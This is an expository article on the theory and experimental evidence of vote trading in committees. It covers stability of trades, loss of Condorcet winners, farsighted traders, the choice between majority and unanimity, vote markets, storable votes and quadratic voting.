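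### What Casella and Palfrey proved

Their main results are:

- *A way to stability always exists.* Some finite sequence of improving trades leads to a stable allocation. This holds for any number of voters and proposals, any separable preferences, any starting distribution with an odd number of ballots on each proposal, and any restriction on which groups may trade.
- *Random selection ends trading.* If every available improving trade has a positive chance of selection at every step, trading ends in finite time with probability one.
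- *Trades between pairs end if they move no needless ballots.* This holds for every selection rule. The condition is that no ballot changes hands on a proposal whose result stays the same, and that any proposal whose result changes ends with a margin of one vote.
- *Unrestricted trading avoids dominated outcomes.* If any group may trade, the outcome of a stable allocation is never Pareto-dominated.

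The proof of the first result relies on the fact that different distributions of ballots can produce the same outcome. If a group has an improving trade, and every proposal the trade changes has a margin of one vote, the group can always reach the same outcome in a way that raises any one chosen member's score. That member receives a ballot on each proposal that turns in her favour and gives up at most one on each proposal that turns against her. In the seven-voter example, voter 1 can give up only her ballot on A and receive one each on B, C and D. All four proposals still fail, but her score rises from 5 to 6.

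Suppose we number the members and every trade raises the score of its lowest-numbered participant. Member 1's score rises whenever she trades, so she can trade only finitely often. After her last trade, member 2's score rises whenever he trades, so he eventually stops trading too. The same reasoning applies to each remaining member in turn.

Proposals with larger margins need separate treatment, because a trader may have to give up several ballots to change the result. Casella and Palfrey give an example in which a member values passing A at 5 and defeating B at 4, and holds one ballot on A and two on B. Both proposals are failing. She trades her two ballots on B for one on A, and both proposals then pass. She gains 1, but her score falls from 13 to 10. Such drops in score can happen only a limited number of times, because a group can always arrange its trade to leave a margin of one vote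 on each proposal it changes. Once a proposal has that margin, later trades in the sequence can preserve it.

The second result follows from the first. From any allocation, some sequence of at most *L* trades leads to a stable allocation, and each trade in that sequence has at least a chance *r* of being selected. The chance that trading stops within the next *L* trades is therefore at least *r*^*L*. The chance that it continues beyond *mL* trades is at most (1 − *r*^*L*)^*m*, which approaches zero as *m* grows.

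This guarantee can be very weak in practice. If the least likely trade has a one in a hundred chance and it takes three trades to reach a stopping point, the guaranteed chance of stopping is only one in a million for every three trades. The actual chance may be far higher, but a committee with a deadline could vote long before trading stops.

These results partly correct a conjecture by Riker and Brams, who thought that trading could reach a stable allocation only if larger groups were forbidden to trade. When larger groups can trade, the trades may cycle forever, but at least one sequence of trades always leads to a stable allocation.

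### How good the final outcome is

The fourth result has a short proof. If the outcome is Pareto-dominated, the whole committee can trade its way to a better one, so the allocation was not stable. The proof assumes, as Casella and Palfrey do, that no member is indifferent between two outcomes. It doesn't work if the whole committee cannot trade together, which is why Rosa, Sam and Tess could get stuck at 6 each when only pairs could trade.

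If all three may also trade together, they can return every ballot. The pairs can then repeat their trades, and this loop can continue forever. Returning the ballots lowers each score from 16 to 14, so the score argument no longer shows that trading must end.

They can avoid this loop by redistributing the ballots instead of returning them. Each member is alone on two motions. Sam takes every ballot on Rosa's two, Tess takes those on Sam's, and Rosa takes those on Tess's. The majority still wins every motion, and each member gets 8. Sam could let Rosa win one of her motions, but she has nothing to offer him in return because Tess holds the ballots on his motions. No pair can gain by trading, and the three cannot all gain, so this allocation is stable.

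Pairs of voters may also fail to reach a better outcome because they cannot trade at all. Casella and Palfrey (2015), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Decentralized Matching Algorithm*, describe five voters and five proposals. Each proposal is worth 10 to one voter and −1 to each of the other four, so all five fail by four votes to one. No pair can change any result, because each proposal needs two more votes to pass and a trading partner can supply only one. Yet if all five passed, every voter would get 10 − 4 = 6 instead of 0.

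Allowing larger groups ensures that the committee doesn't remain at 0, but it doesn't ensure that everyone gets 6. Voters 1, 2 and 3 can trade among themselves so that each receives the other two's ballots on her favourite proposal. Those three proposals pass, and the three voters get 10 − 2 = 8 each, while voters 4 and 5 get −3 each. This allocation is stable because each of the three controls her own proposal and would lose too much by letting it fail, and voters 4 and 5 have nothing to offer in return for support on theirs. The outcome is also not Pareto-dominated, because any change that helps voters 4 and 5 hurts somebody else.

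### Leaving a Condorcet winner behind

As Park and Kadane showed, only the outcome without trades can be a Condorcet winner, so trading can at best preserve one. Casella and Palfrey give an example in which trading loses it:

| Voter | A passes | B passes | C passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +1 | −3 |
| 2 | −7 | +1 | +4 |
| 3 | +1 | −4 | +2 |
| 4 | −1 | +4 | −2 |
| 5 | +4 | −1 | +2 |

Without trades, all three proposals pass, and a majority prefers this outcome to each of the other seven. But voters 2 and 3 both want to defeat A and B. Voter 2 trades her vote on B for voter 3's vote on A, and only C passes. Voters 4 and 5 then trade votes on the same two proposals, and all three pass again. Finally, voter 1 trades her vote on B for voter 3's vote on C, which defeats B and C.

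| Traders | Proposals that pass afterwards | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A, B, C | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +5 |
| 2 and 3 | C | −3 | +4 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| 4 and 5 | A, B, C | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +5 |
| 1 and 3 | A | +4 | −7 | +1 | −1 | +4 |

Voters 2, 4 and 5 all prefer the original outcome, but they can't get it back because Voter 3 now holds three of the five ballots on B and cares more about defeating B than about A and C combined. Voter 2, who made the first trade, ends up at −7.

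Casella and Palfrey (2015) found that three sequences of trades are possible when only pairs trade, and all of them end with A alone passing, so the order of trades does not explain why the committee does not reach the Condorcet winner. When larger groups may also trade, the committee can end with A and B passing, which is not the Condorcet winner either.

A committee of three cannot lose a Condorcet winner in this way. Any two traders form a majority, so nobody trades when there is a Condorcet winner.

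With two proposals, members may trade votes, but the committee still ends at the Condorcet winner. An improving trade has to change both results, because a member who gives up a win on one proposal needs a win on the other in return. The outcome can therefore only alternate between the original one and its opposite, in which both results are reversed. The members form two sides, those who prefer the original outcome and those who prefer its opposite. Everyone who joins a given trade is on the same side, so ballots never pass between sides. Each member starts with one ballot on each proposal, so the larger side always holds most of the ballots on both. Whenever the outcome is the one the smaller side prefers, members of the larger side can trade among themselves to reverse it.

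This explains what happened in the five-member committee at the start of this section. Members 1, 2 and 5 preferred both proposals to pass, so members 3 and 4 could not keep their gains. By the same argument, a committee with no Condorcet winner reaches the opposite outcome, which a majority prefers to the original. In Ferejohn's example, no two members could benefit from the majority cycle. But if larger groups may trade, members 1, 2 and 3 can together defeat both proposals, and nobody can undo that result.

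With three proposals there are eight possible outcomes, and voters no longer divide into two fixed sides. In the example above, voter 3 trades first with voter 2 to defeat A and B, and later with voter 1 to defeat B and C. Voters who want quite different things can therefore trade with each other.

### Traders who look ahead

Voter 2 might have kept her ballot if she had foreseen that she would end at −7. Ferejohn suspected in 1974 that trading might never settle if voters looked ahead, but he did not fully specify how they would behave. Casella and Palfrey worked out one version of the idea in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory* (2018), an earlier draft of the 2019 article, but dropped it from the final manuscript.

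In the draft, traders consider where a chain of trades will end. A chain is possible only if, at each step, everyone who trades strictly prefers the final outcome to the current one. A trader may accept a temporary loss along the way. An allocation is *farsightedly stable* if no such chain leads away from it.

Looking ahead can remove every route to stability. In one example, five voters face two proposals:

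| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −2 | +2 | +2 |

Only B passes at first. Voters 1 and 3 would prefer that only A pass, and they can trade votes with each other to get that outcome. Voters 2 and 4 prefer the original outcome, and they can then trade to restore it. Traders who don't look ahead make both trades and stop at a stable allocation of votes.

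Farsighted traders cannot follow this path, because voters 1 and 3 would end with the outcome they already had. The only allocation they can reach by a permitted chain is the one after the first trade, and voters 2 and 4 would trade away from it. The starting allocation is not farsightedly stable either, because voters 1 and 3 can leave it by a permitted chain. So no farsightedly stable allocation can be reached from the start.

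This result depends on a questionable feature of the definition, which counts voters 1 and 3 as having a reason to trade even though voters 2 and 4 will undo the benefit. Traders who really looked ahead would see that the first trade was pointless and might not make it. Casella and Palfrey also consider a weaker definition, under which an allocation is acceptable if every chain leading away from it ends at an allocation that others would upset in turn. Under that definition, this committee stays at its starting allocation.

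Foresight can also make a committee lose a Condorcet winner that short-sighted traders would keep. Casella and Palfrey show this with another example of five voters and two proposals:

| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| B | −2 | +1 | +2 | +2 | −1 |

Both proposals pass at first, and this outcome is the Condorcet winner. Traders who look only at the next outcome have no reason to trade. But voters 4 and 5 would rather have B pass without A than have both pass. They need voter 3's ballots to achieve this, and voter 3 is happy with the current outcome, which gives a payoff of 3.

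Voters 4 and 5 therefore start by making voter 3 worse off. Voter 4 gives voter 5 his ballot on B in exchange for her ballot on A, and B fails while A still passes. This lowers voter 4's payoff from 1 to −1 and voter 3's from 3 to 1. Voter 3 is now willing to help, because she would get 2 if only B passed. She and voter 5 give all their ballots to voter 4, who defeats A and passes B. Voters 4 and 5 end up better off than at the start, but voters 1, 2 and 3, a majority, end up worse off.

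More generally, farsighted traders who start with one ballot each can never reach a Condorcet winner by trading. The Condorcet winner is the outcome they start with, and no trader joins a chain of trades that will bring her back to it. They therefore keep it only if they make no trades.

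## What vote trading did in experiments and simulated committees

Real committee members may consider more than the next outcome without following a chain of trades to its end. To see how people trade, Casella and Palfrey put 85 students into committees of five and paid them according to how the votes came out. They published the study in 2021, and their June 2017 draft gives the detailed figures.

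### Students who could see everyone's stakes

Each student's screen showed what every member stood to earn on every issue, how many votes each member held, and what would pass if voting took place immediately. Any student could offer one vote on one issue in exchange for one vote on another. If someone accepted, the student who made the offer saw what a trade with that partner would do and could still refuse. Trading stayed open for two or three minutes, plus ten seconds after each trade. The computer then cast every vote the way its holder preferred.

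One kind of committee voted on two issues. It had the same structure as the committee described earlier in which voters 1 and 3 trade to reverse both results and voters 2 and 4 then trade to restore them. Two other kinds voted on three issues. In one of these, the members had the following stakes, with a plus sign for a member who wanted the issue to pass:

| Issue | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
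|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +23 | −23 | +10 | −10 | +23 |
| B | −10 | −10 | +23 | −23 | +10 |
| C | +18 | −18 | −18 | +18 | −18 |

Members earned the points on an issue only if the result was the one they wanted. Without trades, only A passes. That outcome is the Condorcet winner, and the five members earn 153 points in total. The theory predicts three or four trades, after which all three issues pass and the total drops to 125. Member 2's earnings fall from 28 points to 0. In the other two kinds of committee, the predicted trades lead back to the original outcome.

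The students ended a round at a stable allocation 76% of the time with two issues and 64% of the time with three. More than 80% of the final allocations were at most one trade away from stability. In 29 cases, the theory predicts whether a member will end with more or fewer votes on an issue than she started with. The average change was in the predicted direction in all 29, but the shifts were less than half as large as predicted.

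Individual trades fitted the theory much less well. Only 17% of trades in the two-issue committees left both traders immediately better off, compared with 26% and 18% in the two kinds of three-issue committee. Random trading would have produced between 1% and 3%, so the students were looking for gains, but immediate gains for both traders don't explain most of their trades.

Students often hoarded votes, giving up a vote on an issue they cared little about for a vote on one they cared about more, even when the swap changed no result. Casella and Palfrey fitted a statistical model that sorted trades by the rule that might have produced them. It attributed 34% to 41% of trades to hoarding, 6% to 19% to the search for an immediate gain, and 40% to 50% to chance.

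Casella and Palfrey think students hoarded votes as a precaution, since a vote that changes nothing now may become decisive after other people trade. Hoarding does not seem to have been a goal in itself. Students refused about a third of the partners who accepted their offers, and more than two thirds of the refused trades would have moved a vote to an issue the student valued more. They also stopped trading long before they ran out of chances to hoard.

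If so, it was vague caution rather than real foresight. Only 4% to 6% of trades left both traders better off at the end of the round than just before trading. In the three-issue committees, trades that left both worse off were more than twice as common.

The evidence supported the theory's predictions about final vote allocations more than its predictions about individual trades, and Casella and Palfrey's published summary shows the same pattern. This is partly because final allocations are easier to predict correctly. Members who hoard votes and members who seek immediate gains both move votes towards the issues they value most, so their final holdings look similar. Needless trades can also produce stability by accident, because a single-vote swap cannot overturn a majority of more than one vote. In the two-issue committee, one random trade from an unstable allocation has at least a 30%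 chance of reaching a stable one. The students still came closer to stability than simulated random traders, which suggests that they noticed when no gains were left.

The same needless trades limited the loss in payoffs. In every kind of committee, the most common outcome was the one that voting without trades would have produced, which also had the highest total payoff. If the students in the table's committee had traded exactly as predicted, the group's total would have fallen by 28 points. Many groups avoided that loss because their needless trades had enlarged the majorities and left nobody able to reverse the results, and probably not because they showed restraint.

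### Trading with a stranger

Real committee members rarely know their colleagues' exact stakes, so Jones models traders who don't know each other's stakes. In his main examples, eleven members vote on two issues. Each member's stake on an issue is a number between −1 and 1, drawn from a distribution that everybody knows. Two members may trade a vote on one issue for a vote on the other before all eleven vote.

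Such a swap often changes nothing. The partner may already agree with the trader, or the issue may not be close. If *u*₁ is the trader's stake on the issue where she gains a vote and *u*₂ her stake on the other, her expected gain is

2|*u*₁| × P(the vote she gains changes the result) − 2|*u*₂| × P(the vote she gives up changes the result).

The factor of 2 appears because a member gains her stake if she wins and loses the same amount otherwise. When supporters and opponents are equal in number and feel equally strongly, the two probabilities are the same, and it is an equilibrium for everyone to offer the vote they care about less.

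Jones judges the effect on the group by adding up all the members' payoffs, which assumes a shared scale. A trade that changes a result overturns a majority of six to five. The two traders were on opposite sides of that issue, so the other nine members were split five to four, and on balance they lose one average stake. The trade is equally likely to change either issue. Across both possibilities, the group gains only if the difference between one trader's two stakes, plus the difference she can expect between her partner's, is more than twice the average stake.

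If all stakes are equally likely, the average stake is ½ and a partner's two stakes differ by ⅓ on average. The trader's own stakes must then differ by more than ⅔, as they do in one trade in nine. Jones also tries a committee in which most members are nearly indifferent and another in which most are passionate.

| Members' stakes | Average stake | Average difference between two stakes | Difference the trader needs | Trades that help the group |
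|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 11.1% |
| Mostly near 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 24.5% |
| Mostly near 1 or −1 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 1.07 | 0% |

No trade helps the passionate committee. Its members care strongly about both issues, and any two stakes differ in strength by at most 1. A trader therefore gains only the small difference between two large stakes, while the bystanders lose an entire large stake.

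These percentages don't account for the size of the gains and losses, but the average trade also leaves the group worse off. For every 2 units that the traders gain, the others lose 3 in the first committee, 2.5 in the second and 5 in the third. In symmetrical committees like these, the average trade helps the group only if two stakes drawn at random differ, on average, by more than the average stake. This requires most stakes to be small and a few to be large, not just some people to care more than others.

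Trading does much better when one side cares more than the other. In a strongly skewed example, half the members oppose each issue with an average stake of 5/6, and the other half support it with an average stake of 1/6. About 95% of trades then help the group. Buchanan and Tullock had this case in mind, except that here the side that cares more is as large as the other. The benefit shrinks if Jones lets all the members trade in pairs, because each trade is then less likely to matter.

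In another example, 70% of members oppose the first issue and members are evenly split on the second. The stakes are as evenly spread as in the first row of the table, but votes on the two issues are no longer equally likely to be decisive, which changes the trades that members offer. In this example, 18.5% of trades help the group.

Jones also built a hypothetical committee from the 2020 American National Election Survey, in which respondents placed themselves on seven-point scales for government action on economic inequality and for the level of government regulation. In this committee, 38.5% of trades help the group, a higher share than in any of the symmetrical examples, but most trades still do harm. The figure depends on treating one respondent's 7 as equal to another's, and the respondents were ordinary voters, who may care about these issues differently from legislators. Still, the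 result agrees with Casella and Macé's review, which found vote trading typically inefficient.

### Giving every outsider a veto

A committee could limit the harm that vote trades do to members outside them by requiring unanimity. A project would then pass only if every member voted for it, and members outside the trade would vote for it only if they wanted it, so no trade to pass a project could hurt them.

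Uslaner and Davis (1975) extended Riker and Brams's paradox to this rule and found that the problem persists in another form. Some trades that would help the group are not worth making for the members who would have to make them, and the benefit would go to someone who does not trade.

For instance, suppose project X is worth +1 to member 1, −2 to member 2 and +5 to member 3, while project Y is worth −2, +1 and +5 to the same members. Members 1 and 2 could pass both projects if each voted for the one they dislike. Member 3 would gain 10, but members 1 and 2 would lose 1 each, so they refuse. Member 3 has no vote to offer them because she already supports both projects.

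Majority rule wrongs outsiders, then, and unanimity lets good projects fail. Charroin and Vanberg (2024), in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, compared the two costs. They give this example:

| Project | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −4 | +2 | −6 |
| B | +5 | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| C | −4 | +4 | +3 | +3 |

Without deals, majority rule passes only C, for a total of 3. Voters 1 and 3 can each gain 1 by agreeing to pass A and B as well, but voter 2 then loses 6, and the total falls to −1. Under unanimity, nothing passes without a deal. All three voters can gain by agreeing to pass B and C, which gives them 1, 2 and 2.

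To find out how typical this is, Charroin and Vanberg simulated 10,000 committees of each size, with random payoffs that were as likely to be negative as positive. Voters took turns choosing the deal that benefited them most and ignored its effect on outsiders. The table gives average payoffs as multiples of the average payoff under unanimity without deals.

| Voters | Projects | Majority, no deals | Majority with deals | Unanimity with deals |
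|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 18 | 2 | 1.52 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 18 | 6 | 2.98 | 4.84 |

Before any deals, majority rule does far better than unanimity, because unanimity blocks almost every project. With five voters and random preferences, only one project in 32 has everyone's support. Deals reduce majority rule's lead, and the more projects there are to combine, the more they reduce it. With deals, unanimity does better once there are at least nine projects for three voters, or twelve for five.

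Even then, majority rule without deals has the highest average, so a committee that could prevent trading would do best to keep majority rule. The case for unanimity depends on trading being both unavoidable and easy. It is doubtful that trading is as easy in practice as in the simulation, where voters found every profitable deal without effort.

### Deals that people left unmade

Charroin and Vanberg then ran an experiment with 144 participants at Heidelberg University, half under each rule. Groups of three voted on three projects and could talk in a chat box, but their promises were not binding. The groups changed between rounds, so participants had little chance to build a reputation.

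Under unanimity, participants made 74% of the predicted deals that needed two people to give way, but 55% of those that needed three. They made 67% of the predicted deals over two projects and 23% over three. In about a quarter of rounds they agreed on nothing, so no project passed. Unanimity more often led to outcomes that no other outcome dominated and that left everyone better off than passing nothing, while majority rule more often produced the highest total.

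This result is consistent with the simulation, which also puts majority rule ahead with three voters and three projects. The experiment didn't test committees with nine or more projects, where unanimity should overtake majority rule.

The participants also made fewer harmful deals than the simulated voters would have. Under majority rule, they made about 45% of the predicted deals that raised the group's total and 22% of those that lowered it. Charroin and Vanberg suggest that people were reluctant to hurt the third member.

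The traders' own gains may explain why people were more likely to make deals that were good for the group. The two traders together stood to gain between 15 and 21 points when a predicted deal was good for the group, but usually only 6 to 12 when it was bad. Once Charroin and Vanberg control for these gains, the effect on the group no longer helps to predict whether people make the deal. Participants may have cared about the outsider, or they may not have bothered with small profits, and the experiment cannot separate the two motives well.

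Broken promises prevented some deals as well. In one game under unanimity, two voters each had to support a project they disliked. One did so 67% of the time and the other 58%, but they did so together only 50% of the time. Participants complained of betrayal in the chat. Casella and Palfrey's students could not have this problem, because they handed over their votes.

Charroin and Vanberg describe an experiment in which McKelvey and Ordeshook (1980) tested Riker and Brams's predictions. Some committees traded under a ballot system that allowed binding agreements, and others could talk freely. Dominated outcomes appeared as predicted, but much less often when members could talk. Talking makes it easier for members to reach the group-wide agreement that undoes such an outcome.

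### Traces in roll-call votes

Outside the laboratory, nobody can observe what a legislator really wants, and a legislator who votes against her constituents' interests has good reason to hide it. Casella and Palfrey point out that the committee system in the US Congress also conceals trades. If a committee writes two members' favourite measures into one bill, both can vote for it openly and no trade appears in the record.

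Guerrero and Matter (2016), in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, looked for indirect signs in more than 9 million votes that members of Congress cast over 40 years. Their method has four steps:

- They estimate each legislator's position on a single political scale from votes with lopsided results, where nobody has much reason to trade.
- They use these positions to predict votes on bills decided by a margin of five or fewer, and pick out legislators who voted yes when the prediction was no.
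- They treat the bill's sponsors and co-sponsors as the people who benefited from the unexpected vote.
- They check whether those sponsors returned the favour on another bill, and whether both sides would have profited.

They then compare the number of returned favours with the number expected if departures from the predictions were random. The actual number was higher in both chambers, and the excess was larger in the Senate. The network of apparent trades includes 37% of senators and 31% of representatives. It covers 6% of bills in the Senate and 2% in the House, but fewer than one in a thousand votes cast.

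About 63% of the apparent trades in the Senate crossed party lines, compared with 42% in the House. Trading within and between parties fell sharply in the most recent congresses, when the parties were far apart.

The method misses packages inside a single bill, favours exchanged before a bill reaches the floor, and some members of group deals. It can also count votes as trades when they were not. Guerrero and Matter acknowledge that they cannot tell whether any particular pair of unexpected votes was a trade. Two legislators from farming states might support each other's bills simply because both like farm subsidies, and a single left-to-right scale could make those votes look like favours. Comparing them with random departures does not rule this out, because shared interests produce departures that are not random.

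Interviews are also consistent with loose, occasional vote trading. Uslaner and Davis cite a study by Herbert Asher (1973), in which 68% of 22 new House members and 81% of 21 experienced ones said they would trade votes with a colleague. One senior member was willing in principle but spoke of general goodwill: "I never had a specific trade; this happens more often in the Senate."

We can't determine from these sources whether trading in Congress does more good than harm, because that would require knowing the strength of every member's preferences, including those of members left out of the trades. The effect of the voting rule is a little easier to study. Charroin and Vanberg cite research on the European Union by Aksoy (2012), which compared politicians' positions before and after negotiations and found fewer changes under unanimity than under majority voting. In the Heidelberg experiment,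 by contrast, people voted against their own preferences more often under unanimity (31% of votes) than under majority rule (23%). But under unanimity the Heidelberg groups could pass nothing unless somebody gave way, whereas real negotiators may already have dropped proposals that were certain to be vetoed.

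## Selling votes and spreading a budget of votes

In the earlier example of two projects under unanimity, member 3 stood to gain 10 but had no vote that the other two wanted. With money she could have paid each of them 2, and all three would have gained. Many economists have hoped that a market could generally move votes to the people who care most, at least if nobody is too poor to take part.

### A market with no ordinary price

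*Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) gives an example in which three people choose between M and E by majority vote. M is worth 10 to Maud and 12 to Mary, while E is worth 30 to Eve. M wins, although E is worth more in total. If Eve bought the other two votes for 13 each, all three would be better off.

In an open market Eve would not do this, because she needs only one extra vote. Suppose she buys Maud's for 11. Mary's vote can no longer affect the result, so Mary would sell it for less, and the price cannot stay at 11. At a price of zero, more people want votes than offer them. No price makes the supply of votes equal the demand.

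Casella and colleagues avoid this problem by letting traders choose at random between buying and selling. Supply then has to match demand only on average, and a lottery decides who misses out when the two differ. In their model, nobody knows which option the others prefer, and each voter is equally likely to prefer either option.

With the same three stakes, Maud then offers her vote, Eve tries to buy one, and Mary does each half the time. The price is 3, which makes Mary indifferent because she expects 7.5 whether she offers to sell or tries to buy. If she offers to sell, Eve will make the decision and will agree with Mary half the time, which is worth 6 to Mary on average. Mary also has an even chance of being the one who sells, which adds 1.5. If she tries to buy, she has an even chance of getting Maud's vote and ending with 12 − 3 = 9. Otherwise Eve gets it, and Mary expects 6.

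### Why the buyer becomes a dictator

Whoever buys a vote in this example holds two of the three and decides alone. The same happens with any odd number of voters, *n*. Only the two people with the highest stakes ever try to buy, and each asks for (*n* − 1)/2 votes, enough for a bare majority with her own. More votes would be useless, and fewer would leave the decision partly to others. The market works like an auction for the right to be dictator. If the highest stake is clearly above the second highest, the price of a vote is the second-highest stake divided by *n* + 1.

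A dictator who cares a great deal may still be better for the group than a lukewarm majority, but the other voters lose their influence. With nine voters, a given voter gets her way 64% of the time under majority voting and 56% of the time if a randomly chosen voter decides alone. With 101 voters, the figures are 54% and 50.5%. Both approach 50% as the group grows, but the margin above 50% shrinks faster with a random dictator, in proportion to 1/*n*, than under majority voting, where it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

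The dictator's stake has to be very large to make up for this. With 501 voters, the highest stake must be at least about 20 times the average of the others before the market beats majority voting. If stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the market does worse than majority voting with any number of voters. It does slightly worse even for Maud, Mary and Eve when nobody knows the others' sides. Their expected total is 38.75 with the market and 39 without it, and the market does better only if Eve's stake is above 32.

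Casella and colleagues tested the model on Caltech students in committees of five and nine, who had two minutes to trade before each decision. Prices started too high and fell as the students gained experience. In the smaller committees, one of the two students with the highest stakes ended up with a majority of the votes in 62.5% of rounds. In the larger ones, where a majority requires buying four votes instead of two, this happened in 10% of rounds. In the last quarter of the experiment the figures were 80% and 20%, though these come from few rounds.

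The students earned significantly less than they would have under majority voting when several members had stakes close to the highest. They earned slightly more when the highest stakes were well above the rest, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons.

### Letting party leaders trade

The outcome changes again when everyone knows who is on which side. Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2012), in *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, studied a majority of three against a minority of two. In an open market, the member of each side who cares most usually competes to buy control, and neither considers how much her allies care. In theory the minority wins 52.5% of the time, although it has the higher total stake only 22.5% of the time. A buyer may even have to buy votes from her own side, because an ally who cares little would otherwise sell to the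 opposition. Casella and Macé report that in very large electorates the minority can expect to win half the time, however small it is.

Suppose that only the two leaders may trade, and that each acts for her whole group. The majority already controls the decision, so the minority leader has to buy it without knowing what price the other leader would accept. If the majority's total stake is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an offer of *b* succeeds with probability *b*. A minority leader whose side values winning at *v* then expects to gain (*v* − *b*)*b*, which is highest when *b* = *v*/2. Because she offers only half of what winning is worth to her side, she succeeds only when her side cares at least twice as much as the majority, and some trades that would benefit both sides never happen. A theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) implies that no bargaining procedure can prevent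 such failures if the sides are unequal, participation is voluntary and nobody subsidises the deal.

Trading through leaders still does better than an open market. When individual stakes are equally likely to take any value in the range, leaders achieve 96.5% of the best possible total, compared with 95% for majority voting without trade and 84.2% for the open market. Most of the leaders' advantage over the open market exists because the open market does worse than no trade, since leaders gain only 1.5 percentage points over majority voting. In the experiment, the minority won too rarely in every session where leaders of unequal sides traded, and too often in every session with an open market.

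Vote trading can do harm partly because a majority takes everything. Casella and Macé describe models by Xefteris and Ziros in which each option instead gets influence in proportion to its votes, so a vote always has some value. If nobody knows the others' preferences and the two sides are symmetrical, every voter can expect to do at least as well with trading as without. A laboratory test also found gains, though some participants lost. If everyone's preferences are known, trading can again be worse than not trading.

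### Votes that stay with their owners

Members can also express intensity without buying or selling anything. With *storable votes*, which Casella proposed in 2005, each member has a budget of votes for several decisions and may cast more than one on the same decision. Suppose three voters have two votes each for two decisions:

| Voter | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | +4 |
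| 3 | −1 | +4 |

If everyone casts one vote on each issue, A fails and B passes, both by two votes to one. The voters get −1, 4 and 4, a total of 7. If each voter instead puts both votes on the issue that matters most to her, A passes by two votes to none and B by four to none. The voters then get 4, 3 and 3, a total of 10.

Voter 1 could not have achieved this through a vote trade, because she loses on both issues and nobody needs her votes. Storable votes can therefore help a permanent minority that vote trading leaves out. They still harm others, since voters 2 and 3 lose 1 each. They also overturn a Condorcet winner, which is a fault to anyone who thinks a majority should prevail however weak its members' preferences are.

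They do avoid the chains of renegotiation that vote trades can set off, because members don't exchange votes. Each member can spread her votes without a partner's consent, and her choice doesn't change how many votes anyone else has. She may regret that choice after the committee has voted, but she has no trade to reverse.

### Storable votes in the laboratory

Deciding how many votes to save can be hard, because the best number depends on what the others will do. In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) tested whether students could manage it. Groups of two, three or six voted on two or three proposals in turn. Each student had one ordinary vote per proposal and as many bonus votes as there were proposals, and learned her stake in each proposal only when it came up.

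Scores ranged from 0, for a random decision whenever the group disagreed, to 100, for always choosing the side with the higher total stake. Compared with ordinary voting, storable votes raised the score by 38 points in groups of two and 4 points in groups of six, but lowered it by 3 points in groups of three. Across the experiment, the students obtained 93% of the available gain over ordinary voting, presumably the gain that the theory predicted.

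Storable votes help most when there are two voters, because ordinary voting leaves every disagreement between them tied. With three voters, ordinary voting already does well, and storable votes can distort the last decision. A voter who saved her votes because she didn't care about the first proposal may be able to overrule the other two on the last one, even if she doesn't care about that either.

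The students did not calculate their best strategies. In the simplest game, with two voters and two proposals, a student should cast one vote on the first proposal if her stake is below 50 and all three if it is above. Many instead cast two when their stake was middling. But nearly all cast more votes when they cared more, with occasional lapses, and their payoffs came very close to the predictions. For two voters, the theory shows that any strategy of casting more votes when the stake is higher raises the expected total, so voters can gain without calculating precisely.

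### Linking many decisions

Jones worried that people asked how strongly they feel would call every issue vital. A budget of votes prevents this, because a vote spent on one issue can't be used on another. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) took the idea further with a procedure in which, as Casella and Macé describe it, each person declares her stakes in many decisions, but her declarations must follow the pattern that the designer expects. If people typically feel strongly about one issue in ten, a voter facing a hundred decisions may call only ten of them important.

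As the number of linked decisions grows, the results approach full efficiency, and nobody has to pay anyone. This works for bargaining and for dividing indivisible goods as well as for voting. But the designer must know how often strong feelings occur, and a person's stake in one decision must be independent of her stakes in the others and of everyone else's stakes. Casella and Macé admire the result but do not think it is meant for practical use.

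### Why quadratic voting uses a square

In a large electorate with storable votes, a voter generally does best to put every movable vote on her most important issue. The votes then show each person's first priority but not how it compares with her second. One remedy is to give everyone an ordinary vote on each issue and a single bonus vote. Casella and Gelman (2008) found that in large electorates this yields higher expected welfare than majority voting, whatever the weight of the bonus vote, if neither side can be expected to be larger or to care more.

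*Quadratic voting* instead makes each extra vote on an issue more expensive. Casting *v* votes costs *v*² credits, so the first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 more and the third 5 more. Suppose each vote raises the chance of winning by *p*, the voter has a stake of *x* in the issue, and a credit is worth *λ* to her if she spends it elsewhere. She chooses *v* to maximise

*pxv* − *λv*².

The best choice is *v* = *px*/(2*λ*), where one more vote would cost as much as it is worth. Her votes are therefore proportional to her stake, so adding up votes amounts to adding up intensities of preference.

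Other prices don't make her votes proportional to her stakes. At a flat price per vote, she would spend all her credits on the issue where she has the most at stake. If *v* votes cost *v*³ credits, her votes would be proportional to the square root of her stake, so strong preferences would count for too little.

If each voter in the table above has 100 credits and spends them this way, voter 1 casts 9.8 votes for A and 2.0 against B. Voters 2 and 3 each cast 2.4 votes against A and 9.7 for B. Both proposals pass, as they did when each voter put all her storable votes on one issue, but now each voter has also voted on the issue she cares less about.

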